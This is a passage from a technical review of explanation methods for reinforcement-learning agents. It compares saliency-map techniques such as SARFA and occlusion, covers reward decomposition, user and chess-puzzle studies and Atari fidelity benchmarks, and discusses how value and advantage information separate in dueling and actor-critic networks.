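When an action has several components, such as steering and throttle, Q_aa is a matrix. A feature that directly affects only the best throttle can also change the best steering angle, because the two components interact.

### SARFA

Chess has separate moves again, often dozens of them. *SARFA* (specific and relevant feature attribution) is a method for scoring a piece's importance to one chosen move without naming a single rival. In the position that *Explain Your Move* uses to introduce it, White moves a bishop to the square b6, a move written Bb6, and traps Black's rook and queen. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)*, explain what happens when they remove three of the other pieces in turn:

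- Without the white knight that protects the bishop's new square, Bb6 is no longer a good move.
- Without the white queen, Bb6 is still about as good relative to the other moves.
- Without a black pawn on c6, Bb6 loses ground, but only because a different bishop move, Bb4, becomes better.

Puri and colleagues want a high score for the knight and low scores for the queen and the pawn. The calculation has four steps:

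1. Remove the piece to get a new state s′. Find the Q-values of all the moves that are legal both before and after.
2. Measure *specificity*. Apply a softmax to the Q-values in each state, and calculate how much the chosen move's share falls: Δp = P(s,â) − P(s′,â).
3. Measure *relevance*. Leave out the chosen move and apply a softmax to the remaining ones. Compare their shares before and after with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. Then convert it to a similarity between 0 and 1: K = 1/(1 + D).
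4. Combine the two with the harmonic mean, S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is small if either number is small.

SARFA uses the softmax only to measure relative value, and the agent doesn't have to choose its moves that way. A shift in value shared by all the moves cancels in the softmax, so Δp and the score are both zero. SARFA therefore passes the shared-shift test, and its map no longer highlights the white queen.

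The maps also differ between moves, as they should. In another position, *Explain Your Move* shows SARFA maps for the three best moves, and the pawn on g7 is salient only for the queen move that protects it.

### Where relevance goes wrong

The treatment of the pawn is harder to defend. If removing it made Bb4 better than Bb6, the pawn would be the reason White plays Bb6 instead of Bb4. Relevance would still discount the pawn, because its effect is on the value of another move, Bb4.

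The earlier example with three actions shows how large the error can be. The Q-values are 12, 11 and 0, and removing a feature changes them to 12, 11 and 20. The agent switches from the first action to the third, so its choice depends entirely on the feature. For specificity,

P(s,â) = e¹² / (e¹² + e¹¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.731

P(s′,â) = e¹² / (e¹² + e¹¹ + e²⁰) ≈ 0.0003

Δp ≈ 0.731

Among the two remaining actions, the third has a share of about 0.000017 before the removal and 0.9999 after it. This gives

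D ≈ 0.9999 × ln(0.9999/0.000017) + 0.0001 × ln(0.0001/0.99998) ≈ 11.0

K ≈ 1/(1 + 11.0) ≈ 0.083

S ≈ (2 × 0.083 × 0.731) / (0.083 + 0.731) ≈ 0.15

The specificity is high, but the low relevance pulls the harmonic mean down to 0.15. Other changes to the same three Q-values put that score in context:

| Effect of removing the feature | New Q-values | New choice | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
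| Lowers all three by 9 | 3, 2, −9 | First | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lowers the chosen action slightly | 11.2, 11, 0 | First | 0.18 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Lowers the chosen action a lot | 2, 11, 0 | Second | 0.73 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Raises the runner-up | 12, 20, 0 | Second | 0.73 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Raises the worst action | 12, 11, 20 | Third | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The feature in the last row reverses the choice but scores half as much as the feature in the second row, which doesn't change the choice. The feature in the fourth row, like the one in the last row, works only through a rival, but it scores 0.84. The runner-up already had nearly all of the rivals' combined share, so raising it further hardly changes their distribution. K therefore depends on whether a feature changes how the rivals compare with one another, not on whether it works through them. When there are only two actions, the single rival always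 has a share of 1, so K never reduces a feature's score.

SARFA scores also depend on the units of reward. In the corridor, moving the goal to the agent's other side reverses the direction of the best step, but the Q-values differ by only 0.018, so Δp is 0.009 and the score is 0.018. Multiplying every reward by 100 would raise the score to 0.84, although an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value would behave as before.

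SARFA roughly identifies the features that support the action being explained without changing how the other actions compare with one another. Chess players often want this information, because solving a puzzle involves looking at the pieces that make a tactic work, and SARFA's maps helped players in an experiment with puzzles. SARFA doesn't show what would have to change for the agent to choose differently, which is what someone needs to know when investigating why an agent avoided an apparently better move.

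*Explain Your Move* acknowledges further limits. The method removes pieces and never adds them, so it can't show that an empty square mattered. It scores pieces one at a time, which can mislead when their effects depend on each other. Some removals, such as taking away a king, produce illegal positions.

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) learns a saliency map for each action, using a training objective that pushes the chosen action's map away from the others. This should discourage maps that highlight the same features for every action, as object saliency did with the ghost. But it doesn't guarantee a score of zero for a feature that shifts every action's value equally, and it could suppress a feature that matters to two actions for opposite reasons.

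### Splitting a contrast by type of reward

A contrast of 2.5 between watering and waiting shows how strongly the agent prefers watering, but not what it expects to gain. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into meaningful types and train the agent to predict each one separately. If Q_c(s,a) is the expected reward of type c, the ordinary Q-value is the sum over all types. A *reward-difference explanation* subtracts one action's predictions from another's, type by type:

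Δ_c(s,a₁,a₂) = Q_c(s,a₁) − Q_c(s,a₂)

The differences add up to the contrast between the two actions. On the farm with dry soil and pests, we can count the loss from pests as a separate type of reward:

| Type of reward | Water | Wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of watering | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harvest before losses | 18 | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| Loss to pests | −4.5 | −4.5 | 0 |
| Total | 11.5 | 9 | 2.5 |

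Pests appear in the predictions for both actions and cancel out in the difference. The last column explains the preference in terms the farmer would recognise. Watering costs 2 and adds 4.5 to the discounted harvest. The column leaves out soil moisture because it shows expected consequences, not the observations that led the agent to expect them. To find out why the agent expects a larger harvest from watering, we would have to apply one of the feature-scoring methods to the harvest difference.

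With many types of reward, the list of differences can be long. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which keeps the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. If the differences are 4, 3, 1, −5 and −1, the disadvantages total 6, so the explanation keeps 4 and 3. It also keeps just enough disadvantages to show that both advantages are necessary. The −5 is enough, because neither 4 nor 3 outweighs it alone.

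The explanation is accurate only if the separate predictions are, and some training methods produce wrong ones. The earlier hybrid reward architecture (HRA) trains each prediction as if the agent would later pursue that type of reward alone. In a small grid world, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall because it predicted that delaying would let it collect some gold as well as the treasure, although its actual behaviour would never get both. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead train every prediction on the action with the highest total Q-value. They prove that in a version that stores each value in a table, the predictions converge to the correct ones for the optimal policy.

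They also trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft. They expected an agent's preferences near the landing pad to depend mainly on avoiding a crash, but the explanations showed that shaping rewards for speed and distance to the pad governed almost all of them. If those rewards had taken exactly the potential-based form that Ng and colleagues described, they would have cancelled from the differences between actions. Because they dominated instead, either the shaping did not have that form or the agent's predictions were inaccurate.

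Some tasks have rewards that don't divide neatly into types. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, have the agent predict other properties of its future, such as how much fuel it will use or how far it will tilt. A second network combines these predictions into a Q-value. To explain why the agent prefers action a to action b, the method moves in a straight line from the predictions for b to those for a and adds up how much each property changes the Q-value along the way. These contributions always sum to the difference between the two actions' Q-values, and Lin and colleagues call such an explanation *sound*.

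A property with the same predicted value for both actions gets a score of zero. This is correct if the network simply adds its inputs, but can be wrong otherwise. Suppose the network multiplies two predictions, which are 2 and 3 for action a, and 2 and 1 for action b. The Q-values are 6 and 2, and the method attributes the whole difference of 4 to the second prediction. If the first prediction had been −2 for both actions, the Q-values would have been −6 and −2, and the agent would have preferred b. Changing the first prediction equally for both actions changes their Q-values by different amounts, so that prediction can determine the agent's choice and still get a score of zero.

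### A user study of reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested whether separate predictions for each type of reward help people understand an agent. They recruited 124 participants, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four map quadrants at each decision. The agent predicted six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts and to friendly ones.

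At each of 14 decisions, participants first predicted what the agent would attack and then saw its choice. Along with the choice, one group saw bars showing the six predictions for each action, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. At the end, all participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct points.

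The group with both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). Participants who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also did better than those who saw no reward bars (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave a weaker result (p = 0.086).

Prediction accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that any group improved with practice. In four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without help. In three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to information overload. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

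One reason for the gap may be that the explanations displayed values rather than comparisons. The bars showed each action's expected rewards, so participants had to work out the differences themselves across six types of reward and four actions. Each saliency map showed how changes to the game state altered a single bar, so it would have included effects common to every action. But the researchers told participants the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which suggests attention rather than expected reward. The study had no group that saw the differences between actions, so it didn't test whether showing them would have led to better predictions.

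The agent often expected large penalties for damaging friendly forts even when it attacked an enemy. The reward bars revealed this, but the agent's moves alone would not have. The agent had learned its values while still making random moves, some of which hit its own side, and it continued to expect such accidents after the random moves had stopped. Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen the reward bars. To the extent that the expected penalty was the same for every action, it did not affect what the agent attacked. But an attack that shortened the agent's life would also have reduced the penalties it expected later, and participants described the agent as wary of surviving too long. Determining how much the false expectation affected the agent's decisions would have required the differences between the bars.

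## Experiments that score explanations against values and against choices

Anderson and colleagues asked people to predict an agent's next action. Puri and colleagues, who devised SARFA, instead asked chess players to find the best move and tested whether a saliency map helped.

### Chess puzzles with and without maps

The 40 players in the study had Elo ratings between 1600 and 2000, about the level of a strong club player. Each player saw 15 puzzles with an average difficulty of 1800. A puzzle came either with no map or with a map from one of three methods: SARFA, the method of Greydanus and colleagues, or Iyer and colleagues' version of object saliency.

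| | No map | SARFA | Greydanus and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 56.67% | 72.41% | 40.84% | 24.60% |
| Average time | 77.53 s | 67.02 s | 70.95 s | 102.26 s |

Players solved more puzzles with SARFA's maps than with no map, and took about ten seconds less. They solved fewer with either of the other maps than with no map. *Explain Your Move* nevertheless describes the maps of Iyer and colleagues as "marginally better than showing no saliency maps", which contradicts its own table. Swapping the table's last two columns wouldn't resolve the contradiction, since both are below the no-map accuracy of 56.67%. The introduction also reports that SARFA improves on existing approaches by nearly 25% in accuracy and 31% in time, but neither figure follows from the table.

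The paper reports no significance tests. If the 600 attempts were split evenly among the four conditions, each would have about 150, and the 16-point gap between SARFA and no map would be nearly three standard errors. This calculation assumes that all the attempts are independent, but attempts by the same player or at the same puzzle are not.

The maps also worked as hints. They explained the moves of Stockfish, a chess engine strong enough to solve most such puzzles, so a map that highlights the pieces behind its move reveals part of the answer. A map that includes a piece like the white queen, which raises the value of every move, misdirects the player. The results fit this account but don't rule out others, because no player saw a map based on a plain contrast between two moves, which would have removed the shared part of the values without SARFA's other adjustments. Stockfish 10, the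 version in the study, is a search program with a heuristic evaluation, so the study compares formulas and provides little evidence about agents trained by reinforcement learning.

### Agreement with experts

Puri and colleagues also compared the maps directly with human judgement. They took 100 puzzles with a single correct move and asked three experts, all rated above 2200, to mark the pieces that were important for playing it. A majority vote decided which pieces counted. A good saliency method should score those pieces above the rest, which is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen important piece outscores a randomly chosen unimportant one. SARFA had the best curve, with an area of 0.92. The area was still 0.92 after they removed a random unimportant piece from every position.

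SARFA's combination of specificity and relevance also agreed with the experts better than either part alone. This gives some support to the relevance term, even though that term can hide a feature that reverses the agent's choice. But the experts had to mark pieces that matter for playing the correct move, so they might not have thought of a pawn that matters only because it rules out a different move.

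An explanation can agree with experts and still have low *fidelity*, which is how well it matches what the agent responds to. The experts marked what matters in chess, without examining how Stockfish evaluates a position. Suppose the agent on the farm had learned to water whenever the gate is red, because the gate happened to be red on most dry days in training. A faithful map would highlight the gate, but a farmer would mark the soil, so scoring maps against the farmer's marks would favor one that wrongly highlighted the soil.

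### Revealing the screen a few pixels at a time

Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested fidelity without human judges. They trained four DQN agents, one each for Pac-Man (the Ms. Pac-Man game), Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and compared five methods:

- *Occlusion Sensitivity* covers one small square of the screen at a time and records how far the chosen action's Q-value falls. This is the object-saliency formula applied to squares.
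- *Noise Sensitivity* is the method of Greydanus and colleagues, with the DQN's Q-values in place of an actor's logits.
- *RISE* covers random parts of the screen many times and credits each pixel with the average Q-value when that pixel was visible.
- *LIME* divides the screen into regions of similar pixels, hides random combinations of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the agent's output from the regions left visible. Huber and colleagues tried three ways of drawing the regions.
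- *SARFA* compares the chosen action with the others, as before.

The test starts with a screen that is all black or all random noise. It then uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the screen, beginning with those the map ranks highest. After each step, the agent processes the partly uncovered screen. If the map ranks the pixels that matter first, the agent's output should rise early, giving a large area under its curve. Huber and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 states per game.

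They tracked two outputs for the action being explained. One was its Q-value, divided by the Q-value on the full screen. The other was an estimate of its advantage:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − (average of the Q-values of all actions in s)

A shared shift changes the first and leaves the second alone, so the two can favour opposite orders. The farm shows how, with dry soil, no pests and an explainer who averages over hidden features:

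| Features revealed | Q(water) | Q(water) minus the average of the two Q-values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.75 | 0.125 |
| No pests | 16 | 0.125 |
| Dry soil | 13.75 | 1.25 |
| Both | 16 | 1.25 |

A map that ranks pests first scores best if we track the Q-value, because Q(water) reaches 16 after one step, but one that ranks soil first scores best if we track the advantage.

### Different winners for values and choices

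The Atari agents showed the same pattern. With a black starting screen, the average areas were:

| Game | Output tracked | Occlusion | SARFA | Best version of LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Q-value | 3.08 | 0.83 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Pac-Man | Advantage | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Frostbite | Q-value | 5.65 | 1.53 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite | Advantage | 0.59 | 1.22 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
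| Space Invaders | Q-value | 1.01 | 0.74 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders | Advantage | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Breakout | Q-value | 3.16 | 1.97 | 7.48 | 2.13 |
| Breakout | Advantage | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

In all four games, Occlusion beat SARFA on the Q-value and SARFA beat Occlusion on the advantage. Breakout was the only game where LIME led on both outputs. It also had the largest reversal between Occlusion and SARFA, with SARFA doing worse than a random map on the Q-value and Occlusion doing worse than one on the advantage.

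Occlusion and SARFA both blacked out small areas of the screen in this comparison, so the gap between them comes mostly from their formulas. Part of the gap is expected, because Occlusion measures how much a Q-value falls when part of the screen is blacked out, and the test measures how much it rises when part of a black screen is restored. The informative result is that no single map scored best on both the Q-value and the advantage. If the pixels that raised an agent's Q-value also set its chosen action apart, Occlusion should have done well on the advantage too, as it did to some extent in Pac-Man.

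Tuning doesn't explain the split either. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings across the five methods and selected those that did well on the same test, weighting the Q-value and the advantage equally. Selecting this way might have inflated every method's scores, but it should have favoured settings that do well on both outputs.

The Q-value and the advantage are imperfect measures of value and choice. A Q-value includes the advantage, so a map can score well on it by highlighting pixels that matter to the choice. An action's advantage can also rise when the agent switches to a different action. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 12, 11 and 0 on the full screen. The first action's advantage is 12 minus the mean of 7.67, or 4.33. If a partly covered screen gives 12, 13 and −12, that advantage rises to 7.67, but the agent would now take the second action, a switch the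 test doesn't record.

### The colour of the cover

The results changed when the test started from random noise. In Pac-Man, SARFA's area for the advantage fell to −0.74, below Occlusion at −0.52 and a random map at −0.22. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, the random map had the highest advantage score.

Huber and colleagues suspected that the methods' own black patches had caused the result, so they reran the test with grey patches for Occlusion and blurred ones for SARFA. Grey is the average of the noise they used, which may be why it suited this version of the test.

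| Game (random-noise start) | Q-value: Occlusion, grey | Q-value: SARFA, blurred | Advantage: Occlusion, grey | Advantage: SARFA, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2.98 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.12 |
| Frostbite | 3.54 | 1.13 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Space Invaders | 0.07 | −0.75 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Breakout | −0.83 | −0.80 | 0.40 | −0.40 |

The reversal appeared again, clearly in Pac-Man and narrowly in Frostbite. In Space Invaders, Occlusion was slightly ahead on the advantage as well, and in Breakout each method led on the output expected to favour the other. Occlusion's grey patches also did badly on the black-screen test, where its Q-value score in Pac-Man fell from 3.08 to 0.32, so the colour of a patch can matter as much as the choice of formula.

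So the evidence that explaining values and explaining choices require different maps is strong for one kind of perturbation and mixed for the other. The evidence also comes from only one agent per game. Uncovering 1,000 screens gives a good estimate of how a method performs on that agent, but a second DQN trained on Pac-Man could rely on other parts of the screen.

### Replacing the trained weights

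A faithful map should change if the network it explains changes. Huber and colleagues replaced the agents' trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output layer backwards, and compared each new map with the original. Most methods' maps changed a lot. Noise Sensitivity's maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, although that layer most directly affects the agent's decision.

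Huber and colleagues then replaced the blur with black circles, which made hardly any difference. They also replaced the formula, which adds up squared changes in all the Q-values, with the change in the chosen action's Q-value. This made the maps depend much more on the output layer. They conclude that the original formula picks up a general disturbance in the outputs because it takes every action into account.

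The algebra suggests how this happens. In a simple DQN, each Q-value is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. If blurring a patch changes those units by Δh, and W is the matrix of output weights, the Q-values change by WΔh and the score is

½|WΔh|²

With n actions and independent random weights of mean zero and variance σ², the score averages ½nσ²|Δh|². A patch that strongly disturbs the hidden layer therefore tends to score high whatever the weights are. The change in a single Q-value can be positive or negative, so random weights change it unpredictably. But the replacement formula drops both the squaring and the other actions, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

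This check is a weak test of whether a method explains a choice. Occlusion passed it, even though its score changes by the full amount of any shared shift.

### Two scores on two screens

Huber and colleagues also noticed that none of the Pac-Man SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the game score, while maps from all the other methods often did. They point out that the score is a good indicator of the state's value, but that a player doesn't need it to choose the right move.

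This makes the score the closest match in the experiments to the pests on the farm, as long as it helps to predict later points, for example by indicating how far the game has progressed. The evidence is informal, however, since Huber and colleagues do not report how many maps they inspected. SARFA could also have left the score out because its relevance term discounts features that change how the other actions compare. Most importantly, the rules of Pac-Man allow the best policy to ignore the score, but this agent might not have learned to do so.

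An experimenter can test this by changing the digits and watching the agent. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, did so in Amidar, a similar game in which the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. Their agent used A2C, a close relative of A3C, and its maps often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. They ran the game in ToyBox, a version of Atari whose internal state an experimenter can edit, and altered the score in four ways. They reset it to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

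All four changes reduced the agent's total reward, by different amounts, typically because the agent died early. The digits therefore affected what the agent did, even though a good player could ignore them. Some of the edited screens were unlike anything in training, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent used the score in ordinary play. But it does show decision dependence on a feature that, under the rules, seems like it should affect only the value.

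The maps showed little sign of this, since the saliency of the score changed over time in nearly the same way in the edited games as in the original. For object saliency, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. Atrey and colleagues describe all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but their appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four, so the link is better described as weak than absent.

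### Testing claims drawn from maps

Atrey and colleagues first collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 treated a salient area as something the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of what it had learned. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

Some of these claims would be easier to defend as claims about value. One concerns the racing game Enduro, where the agent has to pass a set number of cars. With 13 cars left, the map's emphasis moved from the cars on the road to the countdown, and the researchers wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance". A countdown near its end is a good reason to expect reward soon, but it doesn't indicate which way to steer.

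Atrey and colleagues tested two more hypotheses by editing games. In Breakout, saliency maps often highlight a tunnel through the bricks, so people have inferred that agents aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. When the researchers slid all the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original saliency pattern.

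In Amidar, enemies near the player looked more salient, which suggested the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. But moving the enemies nearer or further away had almost no effect on their object saliency, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04. Atrey and colleagues concluded that researchers should use saliency maps to explore hypotheses about an agent rather than as explanations.

These tests show that people's interpretations of the maps were wrong or too broad, but they don't show that the maps were unfaithful. An agent that always tunnels on the right may expect less reward from a tunnel on the left, in which case a faithful map would change when the tunnel moved. Huber and colleagues similarly object that a hypothesis could fail because the map is faulty or because the observer misread a good one.

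### Later benchmarks

Later studies mostly score maps against choices or rewards. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* tests maps by using them as masks. It keeps the pixels a map marks as important, fades the others into the background, and checks whether the agent still takes the same action. It also removes pixels in order of importance and tracks the probability of the original action, where a smaller area under the curve is better. Neither measure uses the expected reward. The results for the two methods designed for reinforcement learning, all in per cent, were:

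| Environment | Same action: Greydanus and colleagues | Same action: SARFA | Removal: Greydanus and colleagues | Removal: SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 16.9 | 16.9 | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| Enduro | 27.4 | 27.9 | 34.6 | 33.3 |
| Seaquest | 44.6 | 44.8 | 14.4 | 7.6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 46.1 | 42.4 | 39.1 | 18.8 |
| VizDoom | 75.2 | 76.1 | 20.7 | 16.7 |
| Highway driving | 92.7 | 97.6 | 20.9 | 20.4 |

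SARFA did better on removal in every environment, often by a small margin, which fits its lead on the advantage in the earlier benchmark. The two were close on the mask test, but that test also gives high scores to maps that leave most of the screen visible. RISE kept the original action 80% to 93% of the time, although its maps spread importance almost evenly over all the pixels. VisionMask, the paper's own method, scored between 87.8% and 99.6%, but its training objective directly rewards masks that preserve the action.

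*XRL-Bench* (2024), a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, similarly scores fidelity by comparing the agent's outputs before and after masking. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another common measure, the drop in the agent's performance when researchers remove the features that an explanation marks as critical. Like SVERL's outcome explanations, this measures lost reward, so it would assign no importance to pests on the farm or to the arrow on the first road sign.

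No one appears to have repeated the comparison between Q-values and advantages since 2022. Chess papers continue to explain both values and choices. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (2025) explains a value by removing pieces and dividing the engine's evaluation of the position among them. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) explains a choice by identifying what becomes true after one move but not after an alternative. It scores explanations by whether their ideas hold up in continuations the explainer hasn't seen, so the standard comes from the engine's play rather than experts' labels. Eight large language models scored poorly, often relying on surface features of the position.

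For Atari agents, the remaining difficulty is that nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, have built part of what a better test would need. They rebuilt the Atari console as a differentiable program that reproduces the original's memory and screen exactly on 64 games. They know the console's whole mechanism, so they can check explanations of the console against it. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but an ordinary gradient showed no effect on the screen because the cannon's position is a whole number. A smoothed version of the calculation recovered the effect. They have so far explained only the console, and leave trained agents to future work.

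## Whether trained networks keep value information out of their choices

With exact Q-values, a feature that shifts every action's value equally can't affect the choice. A trained network only estimates these values, and it may not learn the same shift for every action. When Atrey and colleagues edited the score on their Amidar agent's screen, the agent tended to die early, although a good player could ignore the score.

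Suppose a DQN on the farm has learned that pests lower Q(water) by 5.5 and Q(wait) by 3.5, when the true figure is 4.5 for both. In dry soil with pests, it estimates 10.5 for watering and 10 for waiting, so it still waters. It then meets an infestation 1.5 times as heavy as any in training. If its estimates keep falling linearly as infestations get heavier, they drop to 7.75 for watering and 8.25 for waiting, so the agent waits. Watering would still be better, because the true values would be 9.25 for watering and 6.75 for waiting.

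The choice flips once the two learned shifts differ by more than the action gap, so a small error can change the choice when the gap is narrow. In the corridor, moving the agent from 10 steps away to 50 lowers both Q-values by about 0.3 and leaves a gap of 0.012. A difference of 4% of the shift would be enough to send the agent the wrong way.

### Separate streams for value and advantage

A designer can build part of the cancellation into the network. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the convolutional layers of a DQN and split the layers after them into two streams. One stream outputs a single number for the state, V(s), and the other outputs a number for each action, A(s,a). With n actions, the last step combines them as

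Q(s,a) = V(s) + [A(s,a) − (1/n) Σ_b A(s,b)]

Without the subtraction, V and A would have no unique values, as with the earlier split into b and c. Subtracting the average A makes the value stream output the plain average of the Q-values. For dry soil without pests, that average is 14.75, and the bracketed term is 1.25 for watering and −1.25 for waiting. Subtracting the largest A instead would make V the value of the best action, but training was more stable with the average.

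In a dueling network, V(s) adds the same amount to every action's value, so the agent can choose actions using the advantage stream alone, as Wang, Schaul and colleagues point out. But both streams take their input from the same convolutional layers, and the design doesn't prevent the advantage stream from responding to a feature that matters only for value.

The driving-game gradient maps mentioned earlier come from this network. The paper shows them for two moments of play in Enduro. The advantage stream responded to nearby cars but to very little when the road was clear. The value stream was still sensitive to the clear road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and to the score.

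The maps suggest that this agent's steering depended little on the score. But they are gradients, so they describe only the effects of small changes to the screen, and two frames can't establish what the agent does across a whole race. Researchers discovered the Amidar agent's dependence on the score by changing the digits, and nobody ran that test on this agent.

The two-stream design can also speed up learning. In a simple maze with 5 actions, the two-stream network learned the Q-values about as fast as an ordinary one. With 10 or 20 actions, where the added actions did nothing, it learned them faster, because it could learn the part that similar actions share once instead of separately for each action.

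### Two levels with the same first move

Actor-critic agents often share most of their layers between the policy and the value estimate. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that this sharing makes agents do worse on game levels they haven't seen. They used Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels, which lets researchers train an agent on some levels and test it on others.

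Their example is two levels of the game Ninja. Both begin with the same arrangement of bombs and platforms, and the best move in both is to the right. A trained PPO agent finishes the first level, which has a black background, in 24 steps and the second, which has a blue background, in 50. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, which, with a discount of 0.99, would be worth 7.86 at the start of the first level and 6.05 at the start of the second.

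The agent sees only part of a level at a time, so the opening frame doesn't show how long the level is. A critic can still predict the value accurately by memorising which backgrounds go with short levels. Changing a level's background would then change the critic's estimate but not the reward the agent earns, whereas pests reduce the harvest itself.

Raileanu and Fergus found signs of this memorising. In one Ninja level, the value predicted by an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly as the agent neared the goal, as if the prediction were based on the number of steps remaining. The values predicted by an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not follow this pattern.

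The cue can reach the policy through the shared layers. Training on the critic's errors adjusts those layers until some of their units respond to the background, and the actor computes its output from the same units. With only 200 levels, the background also helps identify the level, and so predict which moves work at each point in it. The actor can earn reward by learning to jump at a certain spot when the background is black, without detecting the bomb that makes the jump necessary. This rule fails on a new level that has a black background but a bomb in a different place.

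The researchers offer further evidence from six PPO agents trained on between 200 and 10,000 levels. The agents with larger value errors at the end of training scored better on new levels. But the number of levels could explain both the larger errors and the better scores, since more levels are harder to memorise and teach a more general policy, so the correlation doesn't show that accurate values caused the poor scores.

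### What happened when researchers separated the networks

Raileanu and Fergus say that using two networks wasn't enough. They cite earlier experiments in which separate networks made training drastically worse, and they explain that the policy's own training signal is too sparse and noisy for the network to learn useful features from images. Their method, DAAC (decoupled advantage actor-critic), also trains the policy network to predict the advantage of the action taken, while a separate network predicts the state value.

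An extended version, IDAAC, is also designed to remove information about how many steps remain. A small network, the discriminator, receives the policy network's features for two moments in an episode and predicts which came first. The policy network is trained to make the discriminator as uncertain as possible.

The table gives average scores over all 16 games after training on 200 levels, scaled so that PPO scores 100. PPG (phasic policy gradient), the strongest earlier method, alternates ordinary training with phases in which the policy network also learns to predict values.

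| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

IDAAC had the best published result on new Procgen levels in 2021. The paper reports that DAAC and IDAAC also beat all other methods on training levels, but its table shows PPG ahead there. Most of the gain on new levels came from DAAC. IDAAC added 1.4 points, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about 6 across runs, so the results are little evidence of whether hiding the number of remaining steps helped.

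Two variants of DAAC help locate the cause. One kept the separate networks but had the policy network predict the value instead of the advantage. The other predicted the advantage but used one network for everything. Both did worse than DAAC on the four games tested, which supports the claim that training the policy's layers on value harms generalization. Raileanu and Fergus say they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting the advantage helps.

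A later study, *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025), complicates the explanation. The researchers trained PPO, PPG and a close variant of PPG on Procgen, with shared and with separate networks. They estimated the *mutual information* between the networks' internal features and various quantities, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

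The motivating example is an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The number of parts left affects how much reward the agent can still earn, but not whether the current part is defective. Ideal features for the actor would record only which action is best, while ideal features for the critic would record only the value. An agent with only the critic's features couldn't tell good parts from defective ones.

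The trained PPO networks partly followed this pattern. Compared with a shared network, the separate actor held 20% less information about which level it was in, and the separate critic held 35% more. But the separate actor held 37% more information about the state value, even though it was never trained to predict value.

Garcin and colleagues trace this to the agent's experience. The critic's estimates still enter the actor's updates through the advantage, and the resulting policy visited states whose observations contained more information about value. The share of that information that the actor extracted didn't change significantly. So finding value information in a policy network doesn't show that a critic's training put it there.

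The later results also differ from the earlier paper's on two practical points. Separation alone improved PPO on both training and new levels, and the separate version outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters. Having the actor predict advantages did not noticeably change performance.

Value information sometimes helped. PPG trains the policy network on values far more than shared PPO does, and it performs better. The benefit appeared only when the value training used large, varied batches of experience. Such batches probably help because they favour value information that holds across levels, such as being close to a visible goal, over information that applies to a single level, such as a black background meaning that the level is short.

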